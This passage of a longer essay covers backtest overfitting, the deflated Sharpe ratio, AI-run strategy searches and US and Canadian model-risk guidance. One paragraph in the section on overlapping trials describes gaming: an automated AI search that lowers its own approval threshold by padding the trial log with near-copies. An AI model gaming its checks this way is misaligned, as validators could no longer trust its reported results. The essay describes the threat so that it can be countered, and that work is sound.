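Quantopian, a Boston company that closed in 2020, let members of the public write trading algorithms and backtest them on its servers. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and two other Quantopian employees compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. Measures of risk, such as volatility and the largest fall from a peak, predicted later performance better. A machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation among algorithms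 outside its training data.

They also found that the more backtesting an author had done on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

The 2.5% doesn't prove overfitting by itself, because six months is such a short test. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio exactly would explain only 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1.41²) = 11% of the variation in six-month results. The link with the amount of backtesting is better evidence, since luck in the later months should affect heavily and lightly tested algorithms alike. But this wasn't an experiment, and developers may have kept testing the algorithms that gave them the most trouble, which would have disappointed anyway.

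Wiecki and colleagues could look for this link only because Quantopian's own servers ran the backtests. A bank whose developers test models on their own machines would have no record of how many backtests they ran.

### The best of 45 worthless strategies

Statisticians call the underlying problem multiple testing. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* starts with a researcher who tests whether one variable explains another and accepts a result that chance would produce only 5% of the time. If the researcher tests 100 unrelated variables, about five will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

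Suppose a researcher has five years of data and tries 45 configurations of a trading strategy. All are worthless, meaning their true Sharpe ratio is zero, and all are independent. Each measured ratio is a draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√5 = 0.447. A ratio of 1 is 2.24 standard deviations above the centre, so any single configuration has a 1.3% chance of exceeding it. The chance that none of the 45 does is 0.9873⁴⁵ = 56%, so the researcher has a 44% chance of finding at least one strategy that looks good.

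How good will the best one be on average? A reasonable first guess is the level that a single draw has a 1-in-45 chance of beating, since about one draw in 45 should beat it. That level is 2.01 standard deviations. The average is somewhat higher, because the best draw occasionally beats the level by a lot. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use an approximation that allows for this:

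expected best of N ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Z⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the draws below it, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 45 configurations, the two Z⁻¹ values are 2.01 and 2.40, and the formula gives 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 0.447 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

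| Independent worthless configurations | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Chance that at least one exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 45 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 1.46 | Over 99.9% |

A search over four values for each of five hyperparameters tries 1,024 configurations. With five years of data, a search that large is almost guaranteed to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. Bailey and colleagues write that a researcher is "almost guaranteed" to find one after trying more than 45 configurations, which is too strong for 46. To bring the expected best of 1,024 back down to 1, the researcher would need 3.26² = 10.6 years of data.

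How the winner performs afterwards depends on the market. Bailey and colleagues simulated sets of random price paths and picked the path with the best first half from each set. The winners' ratios centred on about 1.7 in the first half and zero in the second. When the simulation included a tendency for gains to reverse, the winners typically lost money in the second half. Real markets sometimes reverse in this way, but the simulation can't show how often.

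### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A validator can't separate luck from skill in a single score, but can ask whether the score is higher than luck would explain. For this, Bailey and López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio. The first step is to calculate a threshold:

threshold = spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios × expected best of N

The spread is the standard deviation of the ratios from all N trials. The second step is to compare the winner with the threshold. For returns that follow a bell curve, the calculation is approximately

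deflated Sharpe ratio = Z((winner's ratio − threshold) × √years)

where Z(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose 100 strategies for trading 453 large American stocks. The model could test a strategy only through tools that recorded every test, so the log of 102 trials was complete. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 for 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts. The threshold was 1.21, which implies a spread of about 0.48. The best strategy was therefore (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07 standard deviations above the threshold, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86.

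Gençay required 0.95 and rejected the strategy. From 2022 to 2025, a period the search had not used, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

The 0.86 means that if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were exactly 1.21, about 86% of five-year backtests would show a ratio below 1.69. It is not the probability that the strategy works. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among the common errors in reporting Sharpe ratios.

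The full formula also allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Some strategies make small gains on most days and suffer an occasional huge loss, so a backtest that misses the worst losses overstates their performance. If the winner's daily returns had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, which describe such a pattern, the same ratio and threshold would give about 0.82 instead of 0.86.

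The validator needs the number of trials and the spread of their results to calculate any of this. The table shows how the verdict on the same strategy would depend on what the developer reported.

| What the developer reports | Threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 102 trials, with a spread of 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 102 trials, but only half the true spread | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 trials, with a spread of 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
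| Only the winner | 0 | Over 0.999 |

The strategy fails the 0.95 test only when the trials are reported honestly. A version record of the winner alone would let the validator reproduce the 1.69 exactly, but it would contain neither of the missing numbers. This is the statistical reason for logging every hyperparameter change, including those a developer abandons within a minute. For this purpose, a change counts as a trial once somebody has run the backtest and could have acted on the result.

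Researchers who specify one strategy before looking at the data have an advantage under this system because they can truthfully report one trial, which sets their threshold at zero.

Deflating the Sharpe ratio does not correct for data leakage. Gençay also tested a strategy that received the next day's returns in advance. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the backtest and 51.5 in the later years, and its deflated ratio was 1.00. A firm still needs a check on time stamps like the one in Attolico's pipeline, or a reviewer who questions Sharpe ratios of 10 or more.

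Luck also matters much less for some forecasts than for others. A lender that picked the best of Lin and Wang's 100 credit models would have overstated its model's performance by at most 0.007, because Lin and Wang had thousands of borrowers to test on. A GDP forecaster with 20 quarters of results, or a fund with five years of returns, is much more likely to be misled if it doesn't count the models it tried.

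### When trials resemble one another

The expected-best formula assumes that trials are independent, but most searches consist of variations on a few ideas. If a developer changes the depth of a decision tree from four to five, the forecasts may barely change. Counting this as a full trial overstates the number of independent trials and sets the threshold too high, which could lead a firm to reject a good model.

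Bailey and colleagues give an example of overlapping trials, though they use it to make a different point. They generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 combinations of four settings, such as the day of the month to buy and how long to hold. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. With 8,800 independent trials over four years, the expected best would be about 1.91; roughly 100 independent trials would be expected to produce a best of 1.27. The figure of 100 is imprecise because it comes from a single simulated history, but the trials clearly overlapped a lot.

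The usual remedy is to replace N with an effective number of trials. One formula uses the average correlation between the trials' returns:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)

With 100 trials and an average correlation of only 0.05, this comes to 17. Another approach is to work out how many independent patterns would account for most of the variation in the trials' returns, which is related to the principal component analysis that Bailey and colleagues suggest.

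These methods can give very different results. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) applied both to a later set of AI searches with about 100 trials each. The correlation formula gave effective numbers between 10 and 32, while the method based on independent patterns gave 6 to 8.

How the trials are counted can decide whether a strategy passes. If the 102 trials behind the strategy with the 1.69 ratio were equivalent to 32 independent ones, its deflated ratio would be 0.94 and it would narrowly fail. The strategy would pass with either 10 independent trials, which would give a ratio of 0.98, or seven, which would give 0.99. Judging by the strategy's later result of 0.18, using the raw count led to the better decision here, but one strategy can't show which method is best in general.

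A developer who wants approval will prefer the lowest available trial count. The validator should therefore choose the method for adjusting the count before seeing the results, and should report the answers for both the raw and adjusted counts. The log also has to include each trial's returns as well as its score, because nobody can calculate the correlations between trials without them. Five years of daily returns for 1,024 trials take up only about ten megabytes.

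An automated search that can see the threshold may also learn to lower it. Padding the log with mediocre near-copies of earlier trials reduces the spread, which can lower the threshold faster than the higher count raises it. Using an effective number instead of the raw count makes this worse, because near-copies reduce that number too. To counter this, Gençay kept the raw count during the search, fixed a minimum spread beforehand and, in some runs, prevented the threshold from ever falling. Gençay used the effective number only afterwards, as a diagnostic.

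With the threshold in place, 36 of 37 searches ended with a report that no strategy was good enough. All 16 searches without the threshold ended with a reported strategy. No strategy from either group had a later Sharpe ratio that Gençay could distinguish from zero.

These results are encouraging about honesty, but they can't show how often the strict threshold would reject a good strategy, because the experiments included no strategy that was known to be good. Gençay also built the second study on the software from the first, so it isn't independent confirmation. The searches used GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and stronger models might find better strategies. Stronger models can also run many more trials, and at the same spread the threshold for a search of 10,000 trials is only about one and a half times as high as for a search of 100.

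### Holdout data in someone else's hands

A log includes only the trials run through it. GPT-4.1 could not test a strategy outside the recorded tools, but a human researcher can download prices and try an idea at home. Researchers also remember what worked in their last job and read about strategies that other people have already searched for. Bailey and colleagues cite Harvey, Liu and Zhu's argument that hundreds of papers claim to have identified hundreds of factors that explain stock returns. A person who starts with the best of these factors, or a language model trained on the papers, is relying on a large search that is not in any firm's log.

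An incomplete log is still useful, because the threshold rises slowly once the number of trials is large. If half of the 102 trials had been missing from Gençay's log, the threshold would have been 1.09 instead of 1.21 and the deflated ratio 0.91 instead of 0.86, so the strategy would still have failed. Reporting only one trial or a handful seriously distorts the result.

A log cannot capture every idea a developer tries, so a firm can also use holdout data, which the developer never sees. Before modelling begins, someone else sets aside, say, the latest two years of data. When the developer has finished, that person runs the frozen version, identified by its hash, once on the hidden data and sends the result to the validator. However many ideas the developer tried on the older data, they could not have fitted any of them to chance patterns in the hidden years.

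This works only if the keeper and the developer are different people. Bailey and colleagues note that critics often distrust holdout tests because the researcher had access to the full sample anyway. The person responsible for data ingestion is a natural keeper because they already store the data vintages and have no stake in the model's score. Separating the roles would also prevent a developer from choosing test data that makes a model look good, which prosecutors allege Jian Wu did at Two Sigma.

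Holdout data become less reliable with repeated use. If developers submit 20 worthless and independent versions to the same two hidden years, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1.90 ÷ √2 = 1.34, so the holdout test suffers from the selection bias it was meant to remove. The keeper therefore also needs to log every request, and the validator should deflate the holdout result to account for the number of requests. The keeper can also make the data last longer by revealing less. Under a method that Gençay borrows from Blum and Hardt, developers learn only whether a version beat the previous best by a fixed margin, not its score, so each request gives them less to adjust to.

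A second weakness is that hidden periods are usually short. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, which many funds would be glad to have, needs about (2 ÷ 0.6)² = 11 years of results to pass the conventional test of significance. Over a two-year holdout, it would show a negative ratio about one time in five. After four years, the plausible range for the true ratio of Gençay's rejected strategy still ran from −0.80 to 1.14. A holdout test of this length can show that a backtested ratio of 1.69 was badly inflated, but it can't distinguish a modest strategy from a worthless one. Holding back more years would make the test more precise but leave the developer less training data. If the firm retrains the model on all the data after the model passes, it will be using a version that nobody has tested.

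It is also hard to hide a period that everybody lived through. A developer who has never opened the file for 2020 still knows that shares crashed that March, and can build a model that is cautious at the right time. Language models raise the same problem, since GPT-4.1's training text ran into 2024 and may have included news about more than half of the years that Gençay held back. This information could only have helped the strategies in that experiment, and they still failed. If one had succeeded, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

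Testing a strategy on data collected after it was designed avoids this problem. Bailey and colleagues praise the researchers Leinweber and Sisk for presenting an investment strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on new data six months later. A firm can do the same privately by freezing a version and recording its forecasts for a year before anyone relies on them. But after a year, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 is on average only one standard deviation better than a worthless one. The firm will often have to decide whether to use the strategy before it has enough new data to judge it, and for that decision it needs the count of discarded trials.

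## United States bank guidance: what changed between 2011 and 2026

Developers have little reason to volunteer how many trials they ran to get a good backtest, and a firm in a hurry may not want to pay for record-keeping, so an outsider sometimes has to insist on both. For American banks, the outsiders are federal examiners, who read internal files and tell managers what to fix. From April 2011, their main guidance for assessing models was SR 11-7, named after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it.

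On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) with SR 26-2. The new guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies wanted each bank to fit its controls to its own risks.

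The agencies withdrew several related documents at the same time. These included the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Examiners therefore lost some of their more detailed instructions too.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
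| Who may validate | People who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Experts independent enough to be objective; quality depends on rigour, not organisational structure |
| Changes to code | Only approved people can make them, and the bank logs every one | No equivalent |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one, with about a dozen suggested entries | Common industry practice; enough information to understand the risks |
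| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate" documentation helps |
| Force | All supervised banks should bring their policies into line | Examiners won't criticise a bank for non-compliance |

### Independence and rigour

In 2011 the agencies said that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. They believed that critics had better incentives when they were further removed from the developers. The agencies therefore generally expected validators to have no role in building or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers could do some of the validation work, but an independent person then had to review it critically and carry out further checks. The agencies also suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

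The agencies wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept "sufficient independence" in their 2026 description of effective challenge, but also wrote that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". They mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators only briefly, saying that clear roles can help. They dropped the expectations about who has a stake in the verdict, who checks the developers' own tests and how banks pay validators.

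JPMorgan's experience in 2012 supports the new emphasis. Its Model Review Group was outside the trading unit, as the 2011 guidance recommended, but still approved a model whose flaws it knew about. At AXA Rosenberg, an asset manager that the bank guidance didn't cover, an employee's rigorous work achieved little while Barr Rosenberg controlled the model, which suggests that independence matters too. A bank's model review needs to be both rigorous and independent, because neither quality can make up for a complete lack of the other.

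Independence is also much easier to check than rigour. An examiner can tell from an organisation chart and a few pay records whether a validator answers to the head of trading. The examiner has to understand the model and redo part of the work to tell whether a review was rigorous. A bank with a weak review may find it easier to defend under the new wording because fewer people can contradict it.

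The 2011 and 2026 guidance both allow a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it. The 2011 guidance addressed cases where validation wasn't feasible, for example because there was too little data. The bank was supposed to record this, tell senior managers and add other controls. Risk staff who granted a temporary exception were supposed to control it with measures such as a deadline for finishing the validation. The 2026 guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a good reason to use an unvalidated model. The bank should still tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely, but the guidance doesn't mention a deadline.

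That may be sensible when fraudsters start using a new trick and the bank has a partly tested model that catches them. But JPMorgan's traders could also have claimed an urgent business need in January 2012, when they wanted a new model to end their limit breach. A bank can guard against this by letting only someone outside the business unit decide what is urgent, and by setting its own deadline.

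### Who may change the code

One sentence in the 2011 guidance came close to requiring both separation of duties and version control. Banks were to use change-control procedures to ensure that a model's code was correct, that it "cannot be altered except by approved parties", and that every change was logged so that others could audit it.

SR 26-2 contains no equivalent. The word "code" appears only in a passage about outside vendors, who may refuse to share theirs. The closest surviving passages are about clear policies, effective controls and naming the people responsible for each stage of a model's life. A bank could do all of this and still let a developer edit a live model without any record of the change.

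The agencies also removed most of their guidance on model changes in general. In 2011 they expected banks to validate material changes before using them, and to have an independent review when they adjusted or recalibrated a model that had performed badly. A cautious bank could have extended that review to routine retraining. The agencies also recommended testing the forecasts of the original and adjusted models side by side against actual results. Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, and the timing of later validation depends on several factors, including how often and how extensively the model changes.

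This flexibility has some advantages for machine learning. The old guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, which is too seldom for a model that a bank retrains every month and probably too often for one that hasn't changed since 2019. A bank that follows the new wording could review the first model more often and the second less. But it would need the log, which the agencies no longer mention, to know how often each model changes.

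The old sentence covered only code, so its loss matters somewhat less than it might seem. A bank could have followed it fully and still kept its trained parameters in an open database, as Two Sigma did. It also didn't require anyone to read the log. A bank would be wise to keep the rule as internal policy, extend it to parameters, data and settings, and name someone to read the log.

Neither version of the guidance calls for developers to count the trials they discard. In 2011 the agencies wanted documented evidence for every modelling choice, and in 2026 they want validators to examine the "quality and extent" of the development evidence. A validator could cite either passage to request the count, but a developer could reasonably reply that the agencies never mentioned it.

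### Inventories and documentation

The 2011 guidance called for one party at each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory of models. The inventory was to record each model's purpose, actual use, any restrictions, inputs and outputs, date of last update and any exceptions to policy, and whether the model was working properly. It was also to name the people responsible for development and validation and give the dates of past and planned reviews. An auditor could use the inventory to check whether the same person was named for both duties.

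The agencies now describe model inventories as "common industry practice". They say an effective inventory contains enough information to understand the bank's model risks, separately and together, but they leave the contents to the bank. The change probably won't matter much to a large bank that has spent fifteen years building an inventory and would struggle to manage without it, but a bank that is growing past $30 billion in assets and starting its first inventory gets less help than before.

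Two smaller deletions could matter when an old error is found. The 2011 inventory included recently retired models, while the new one covers only models in development or in use. AXA Rosenberg's clients were entitled to compensation for a model version that the firm had replaced before they learned of the error. The new guidance also drops the 2011 call for a separate entry for each model variation that needed its own validation, with cross-references between variations. Those cross-references could have helped a firm in Aegon's position find every fund that used a copy of the faulty model. Neither inventory includes a version identifier, and the date of the last update shows that something changed but not what.

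Under the 2011 guidance, documentation should let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. This is a weaker standard than being able to rerun a forecast without the developer's help, but it is specific enough that a bank can fail to meet it. The agencies also observed that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so. SR 26-2 has two sentences on documentation, which say that adequate documentation helps with continuity, with tracking recommendations and exceptions, and with repairs. Elsewhere it still calls for validators to document a model's design, including the main choices and judgements, which may preserve much of the old content for models that get a full validation.

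### Which banks and models are covered

*Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve's 2011 covering letter, applied that year's guidance to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowances for size and complexity. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do unusual business.

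The agencies have also narrowed the definition of a model. It now covers "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's 2012 spreadsheet model would still count because its method was statistical. But the agencies have deleted their 2011 warning that spreadsheets are particularly prone to model risk.

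Some forecasts are harder to classify. The invented bank's managers could plausibly call its average of past default rates a simple calculation. Yet changing one setting could move expected losses on a large credit card portfolio by hundreds of millions of dollars. A bank would do better to consider how much depends on a calculation before considering how complex it is.

The guidance covers most machine learning. Its principles apply to traditional statistical models and to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models", which include boosted trees that predict card defaults. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they wrote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

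The exclusion changes little for many uses of a chatbot. The 2011 definition covered only methods with quantitative output, so a program that drafts letters to customers was arguably never a model. The exclusion matters more for a language model that reads a company's accounts and estimates its probability of default. The old guidance would presumably have covered such a system, but the new guidance does not. A bank that replaced its boosted trees with a language model would therefore move the forecast out of the guidance, even though the forecast might become harder to validate.

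The guidance can also cover only part of the process that produces a forecast. If a bank feeds a generative tool's score into an ordinary credit model, the guidance covers the credit model, and its validator can question the quality of the score. An opinion column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), notes that auditors already trace data from generative tools through credit models into the reserves for expected losses.

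The column defends the agencies' decision, arguing that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework and that banks remain responsible for the risks. A second column, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Both arguments are correct but incomplete. Until new guidance arrives, a bank can apply the parts of SR 26-2 that don't depend on the technology, such as checking outputs against actual outcomes.

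### What "no supervisory criticism" means

The 2011 letter ended with an instruction to all banks to make sure their policies were consistent with the guidance. SR 26-2 contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners routinely issue such criticism by describing a problem in a confidential report, and the bank has to fix the problem or risk an order or a fine.

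Under a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model ...". An unsafe or unsound practice is, roughly, one that departs from prudent banking and could cause serious losses. The FDIC's own notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), states that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. The joint text lacks the word "alone", but read with its footnote, it probably means the same thing.

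Under the old guidance, an examiner who found that a bank kept no log of changes to its models could point to the sentence about code and ask the bank to comply. Now the examiner has to explain why the missing log is dangerous at that particular bank. This should be possible if the model sets the bank's loan-loss allowance, because an unnoticed change could distort the bank's accounts. It probably isn't possible if the model chooses which customers receive a brochure, and many people would say the examiner should leave the bank alone in that case.

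The legal change is modest on paper. The footnote refers to regulations on supervisory guidance that the agencies adopted in 2021, under which examiners already weren't supposed to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow guidance. The second American Banker column also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That act gives Congress a chance to reject new rules, and it defines them broadly enough to include some that aren't binding. The finding therefore doesn't show that SR 11-7 had full supervisory force, although the column interprets it that way.

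Banks had reasons to comply with the guidance whatever its legal status, since few managers want to argue about that with their examiner. The explicit promise in SR 26-2 makes it easier for them to do so.

### A costly checklist

Critics of SR 11-7 argued that it made banks misdirect scarce expertise. The consultancy KPMG describes banks devoting a lot of validation work to low-risk models, running sensitivity tests as a formality, and holding annual reviews mainly because the guidance called for them.

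Reviewing immaterial models as thoroughly as material ones can waste a lot of time. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models, of which 150 are material, and spends three days a year reviewing each one. It spends 2,550 of those 3,000 days on models that could do it little harm. Under SR 26-2, the bank may instead identify the immaterial models and monitor them, along with any conditions that could make them material. If this takes half a day a year per immaterial model, the bank saves 2,125 days. That is enough to give each material model about 14 more days of review, and a validator can recalculate a model's results from its written method in two weeks.

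Slow approval also carries risk, because a bank can't use a new fraud model during the months it spends validating it. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association asked the government for an approach that weighed controls against the benefits of AI (CBA, 2025). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, similarly warned that outdated frameworks were delaying tools for detecting fraud and managing risk (*Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*).

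However, the 2011 text didn't require most of this. The agencies wanted validation to match a model's materiality, and an annual review could just confirm earlier work. The excess seems to have come from how banks and examiners applied the guidance. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it didn't require them to validate their models every year. Rewriting the guidance may have been the only practical way to change how it was applied, but the checklist argument hardly applies to the sentence about code, because version-control software logs changes automatically and the time it takes doesn't depend on how many models are minor.

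### The validator's hand

The case for the old guidance is that it gave validators more leverage when they wanted to delay a profitable model. The head of the business is senior, impatient and usually better paid than the validator. Under SR 11-7, the validator could reply that examiners expected risk staff to have authority to restrict models, and expected a model with significant deficiencies not to be used except under very tight constraints. The prospect of objections from examiners might sway even a manager who didn't care about the deficiencies. SR 26-2 still calls for validators with enough standing to bring about changes, but it contains neither expectation, and the business head can now answer that the bank won't face criticism for ignoring the guidance.

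Some evidence suggests that the old text strengthened validators. *US model risk rules put lions back in their cages*, a Risk.net article, describes an earlier period when many large banks had a handful of validators, who sometimes approved models without asking how they would be used. It reports a shift towards central control. When the Bank Policy Institute called for the repeal of SR 11-7, senior model-risk executives at American banks disagreed, as Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*. They wanted supervisors and auditors to treat models consistently. The executives had an interest in keeping the guidance because it helped to justify their departments, but they also do the work it covers, and it is unusual for people in an industry to ask its regulator to keep a rule.

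The London Whale losses are a serious problem for this view. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan approved its new value-at-risk model. SR 11-7 warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and it advised comparing a changed model with its predecessor. JPMorgan approved the model anyway, and the OCC, which had helped write the guidance, didn't question it. Strong wording therefore doesn't protect a bank unless somebody acts on it, though it's hard to see how weaker wording would have helped.

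On balance, the agencies had good reason to stop expecting yearly reviews of minor models. They could have done so and still kept the rules on code changes and on who may validate. The case for dropping those rules is much weaker, because they impose little burden and validators most need to cite them in an argument.

### How banks have responded since April

There is little evidence so far, and much of it comes from firms that sell software or advice to banks. MathWorks, which makes modelling software, reports that the new guidance came without notice and initially caused confusion. On a call the Bank Policy Institute held with banks shortly afterwards, few participants were ready to commit to a plan, even though the institute had campaigned to get rid of the old guidance.

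ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* summarises an industry webinar at which the model-risk specialist Kevin Oden pointed out that the familiar structure of development, validation and governance remains. Banks have more freedom to adjust that structure, and more need to explain and defend their choices. In July 2026, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, a briefing from the consultancy CRA, described banks as still revisiting their arrangements.

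By early December 2026 there were no public figures on how many banks had cut reviews, moved validators or stopped logging changes. Large banks have reason to move slowly, because they have already paid for their existing procedures and a later administration could restore the old expectations. If the new guidance does weaken controls, the effects will probably appear first in new models, and outsiders may not see them until something goes wrong.

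Examiners still pay attention to AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they had begun to ask about it during routine examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). That month, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to abandon recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. State attorneys general have also asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies on agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

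In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. They had asked banks about AI and machine learning once before, in March 2021, as ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported. In July CRA still described the new request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. By then the OCC had issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about generative and agentic systems.

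## Canada's Guideline E-23 and India's 2026 guidance: roles and inventory fields

Canada's supervisor, OSFI, published the final text of Guideline E-23 on 11 September 2025, seven months before the American agencies shortened their guidance. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all models at every financial institution that OSFI regulates, including insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign banks, whereas the 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions. OSFI gave firms almost 20 months to prepare, though they had asked for three years.

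### Who may hold which role

Canada's Guideline E-23 defines five main roles. The owner coordinates a model's development, deployment and monitoring, and keeps its records. The developer designs, tests and documents the method. The reviewer assesses whether the method, data and performance are sound. The approver, often a committee, decides whether the firm may use the model. The user relies on its output to make decisions. None of the five is specifically responsible for loading the data or releasing the forecast, so a firm that wants to separate these duties from the others has to add roles for them.

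A model's owner "may also be the model developer or user", which is practical because a mortgage department often knows best what its forecast has to do. But a firm's policies should ensure "appropriate independence and objectivity", and the review should be independent of development.

The only clear boundary is therefore between developing a model and reviewing it. Suppose a trader owns, builds and uses a risk model, a colleague at the next desk reviews it, and the head of trading approves it. The reviewer had no part in development, so the firm could argue that it followed the wording. OSFI would probably reply that this isn't an "appropriate" level of independence for an important model, but the guideline doesn't define "appropriate".

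E-23 also leaves each firm to decide who should have write access to a live model. When firms asked whether developers should write code in production systems, OSFI declined to specify and recommended that the teams involved collaborate. The guideline does say that firms should deploy models under change control, and Two Sigma's open database would have been hard to reconcile with that principle.

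Many banks separate the roles further than E-23 clearly requires. In ProSight's 2026 survey, *Professionals Assess Practice Under SR 11-7*, 89% of institutions had their model-risk staff report to an independent control group, such as the risk department. A sensible minimum for a Canadian firm would be to bar a model's owner and users from reviewing it, and to keep developers from releasing their own changes.

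### From raw data to retirement

The second half of E-23 covers the model lifecycle. Firms should document the lineage of their data, meaning where each item came from and what was done to it. Firms objected that this would be difficult across many systems. OSFI kept the expectation but said the effort should depend on the model's risk rating and on how much each item matters to the model. Firms should also control how staff handle missing or inaccurate values. Such controls would address the problem Muralidhar and colleagues described, in which a team cleaned data by hand and left no record.

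Under E-23, developers should document their assumptions, tests and use of expert judgement, including which experts took part and how they affected the output. A bank would therefore have to explain who chose the weights on its economic scenarios. E-23 also calls for criteria for choosing between models and a record of the developers' performance tests but, like the American guidance, doesn't mention counting discarded trials.

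Under Guideline E-23, a review should follow any modification, including changes to algorithms, parameters or supporting systems, and any significant change in the data. This is broader than the sentence about code in the 2011 American guidance, and would cover the parameter changes that prosecutors allege at Two Sigma. Read literally, it would also cover every monthly retraining, but OSFI lets firms set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed.

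The approval rules are weaker because a firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has safeguards in place or if the "model stakeholder group" justifies using the model. That group includes the users, so someone outside the business unit should judge the justification, as with claims of urgent business need under the American guidance.

Before deployment, the firm should test the model in the live system and check that live data are consistent with the development data. It should then monitor the model against set thresholds, have a plan for when it fails, and watch for outside changes such as a new version of a software library. OSFI also warned that models run outside production systems may deserve a higher risk rating, because those systems' controls don't protect them. When a firm retires a model, it should tell the people who depend on it and keep the model and its documents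 for a set period as a benchmark or fallback.

### A sample inventory entry

Appendix 1 of E-23 lists 17 inventory fields. The first six apply to every model a firm identifies, and the other 11 apply only to models with more than negligible risk.

In the invented example below, a lender uses gradient-boosted trees to forecast what share of its 150,000 mortgages will be at least 90 days late a year from now. One predictor is a regional house-price index. The supplier stops publishing it, so the lender drops the predictor and retrains the model.

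| Field | Before | After | What a supervisor can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ID | M-147 | Same | Which model is this? |
| Name, features and use | Mortgage arrears forecast, boosted trees, 36 predictors | 35 predictors | What does it forecast, and how? |
| Risk rating | High | Same | How much harm could it do? |
| Owner | L. Tremblay, mortgage lending | Same | Who has to get a problem fixed? |
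| Developer | K. Singh, credit modelling | Same | Who built it? |
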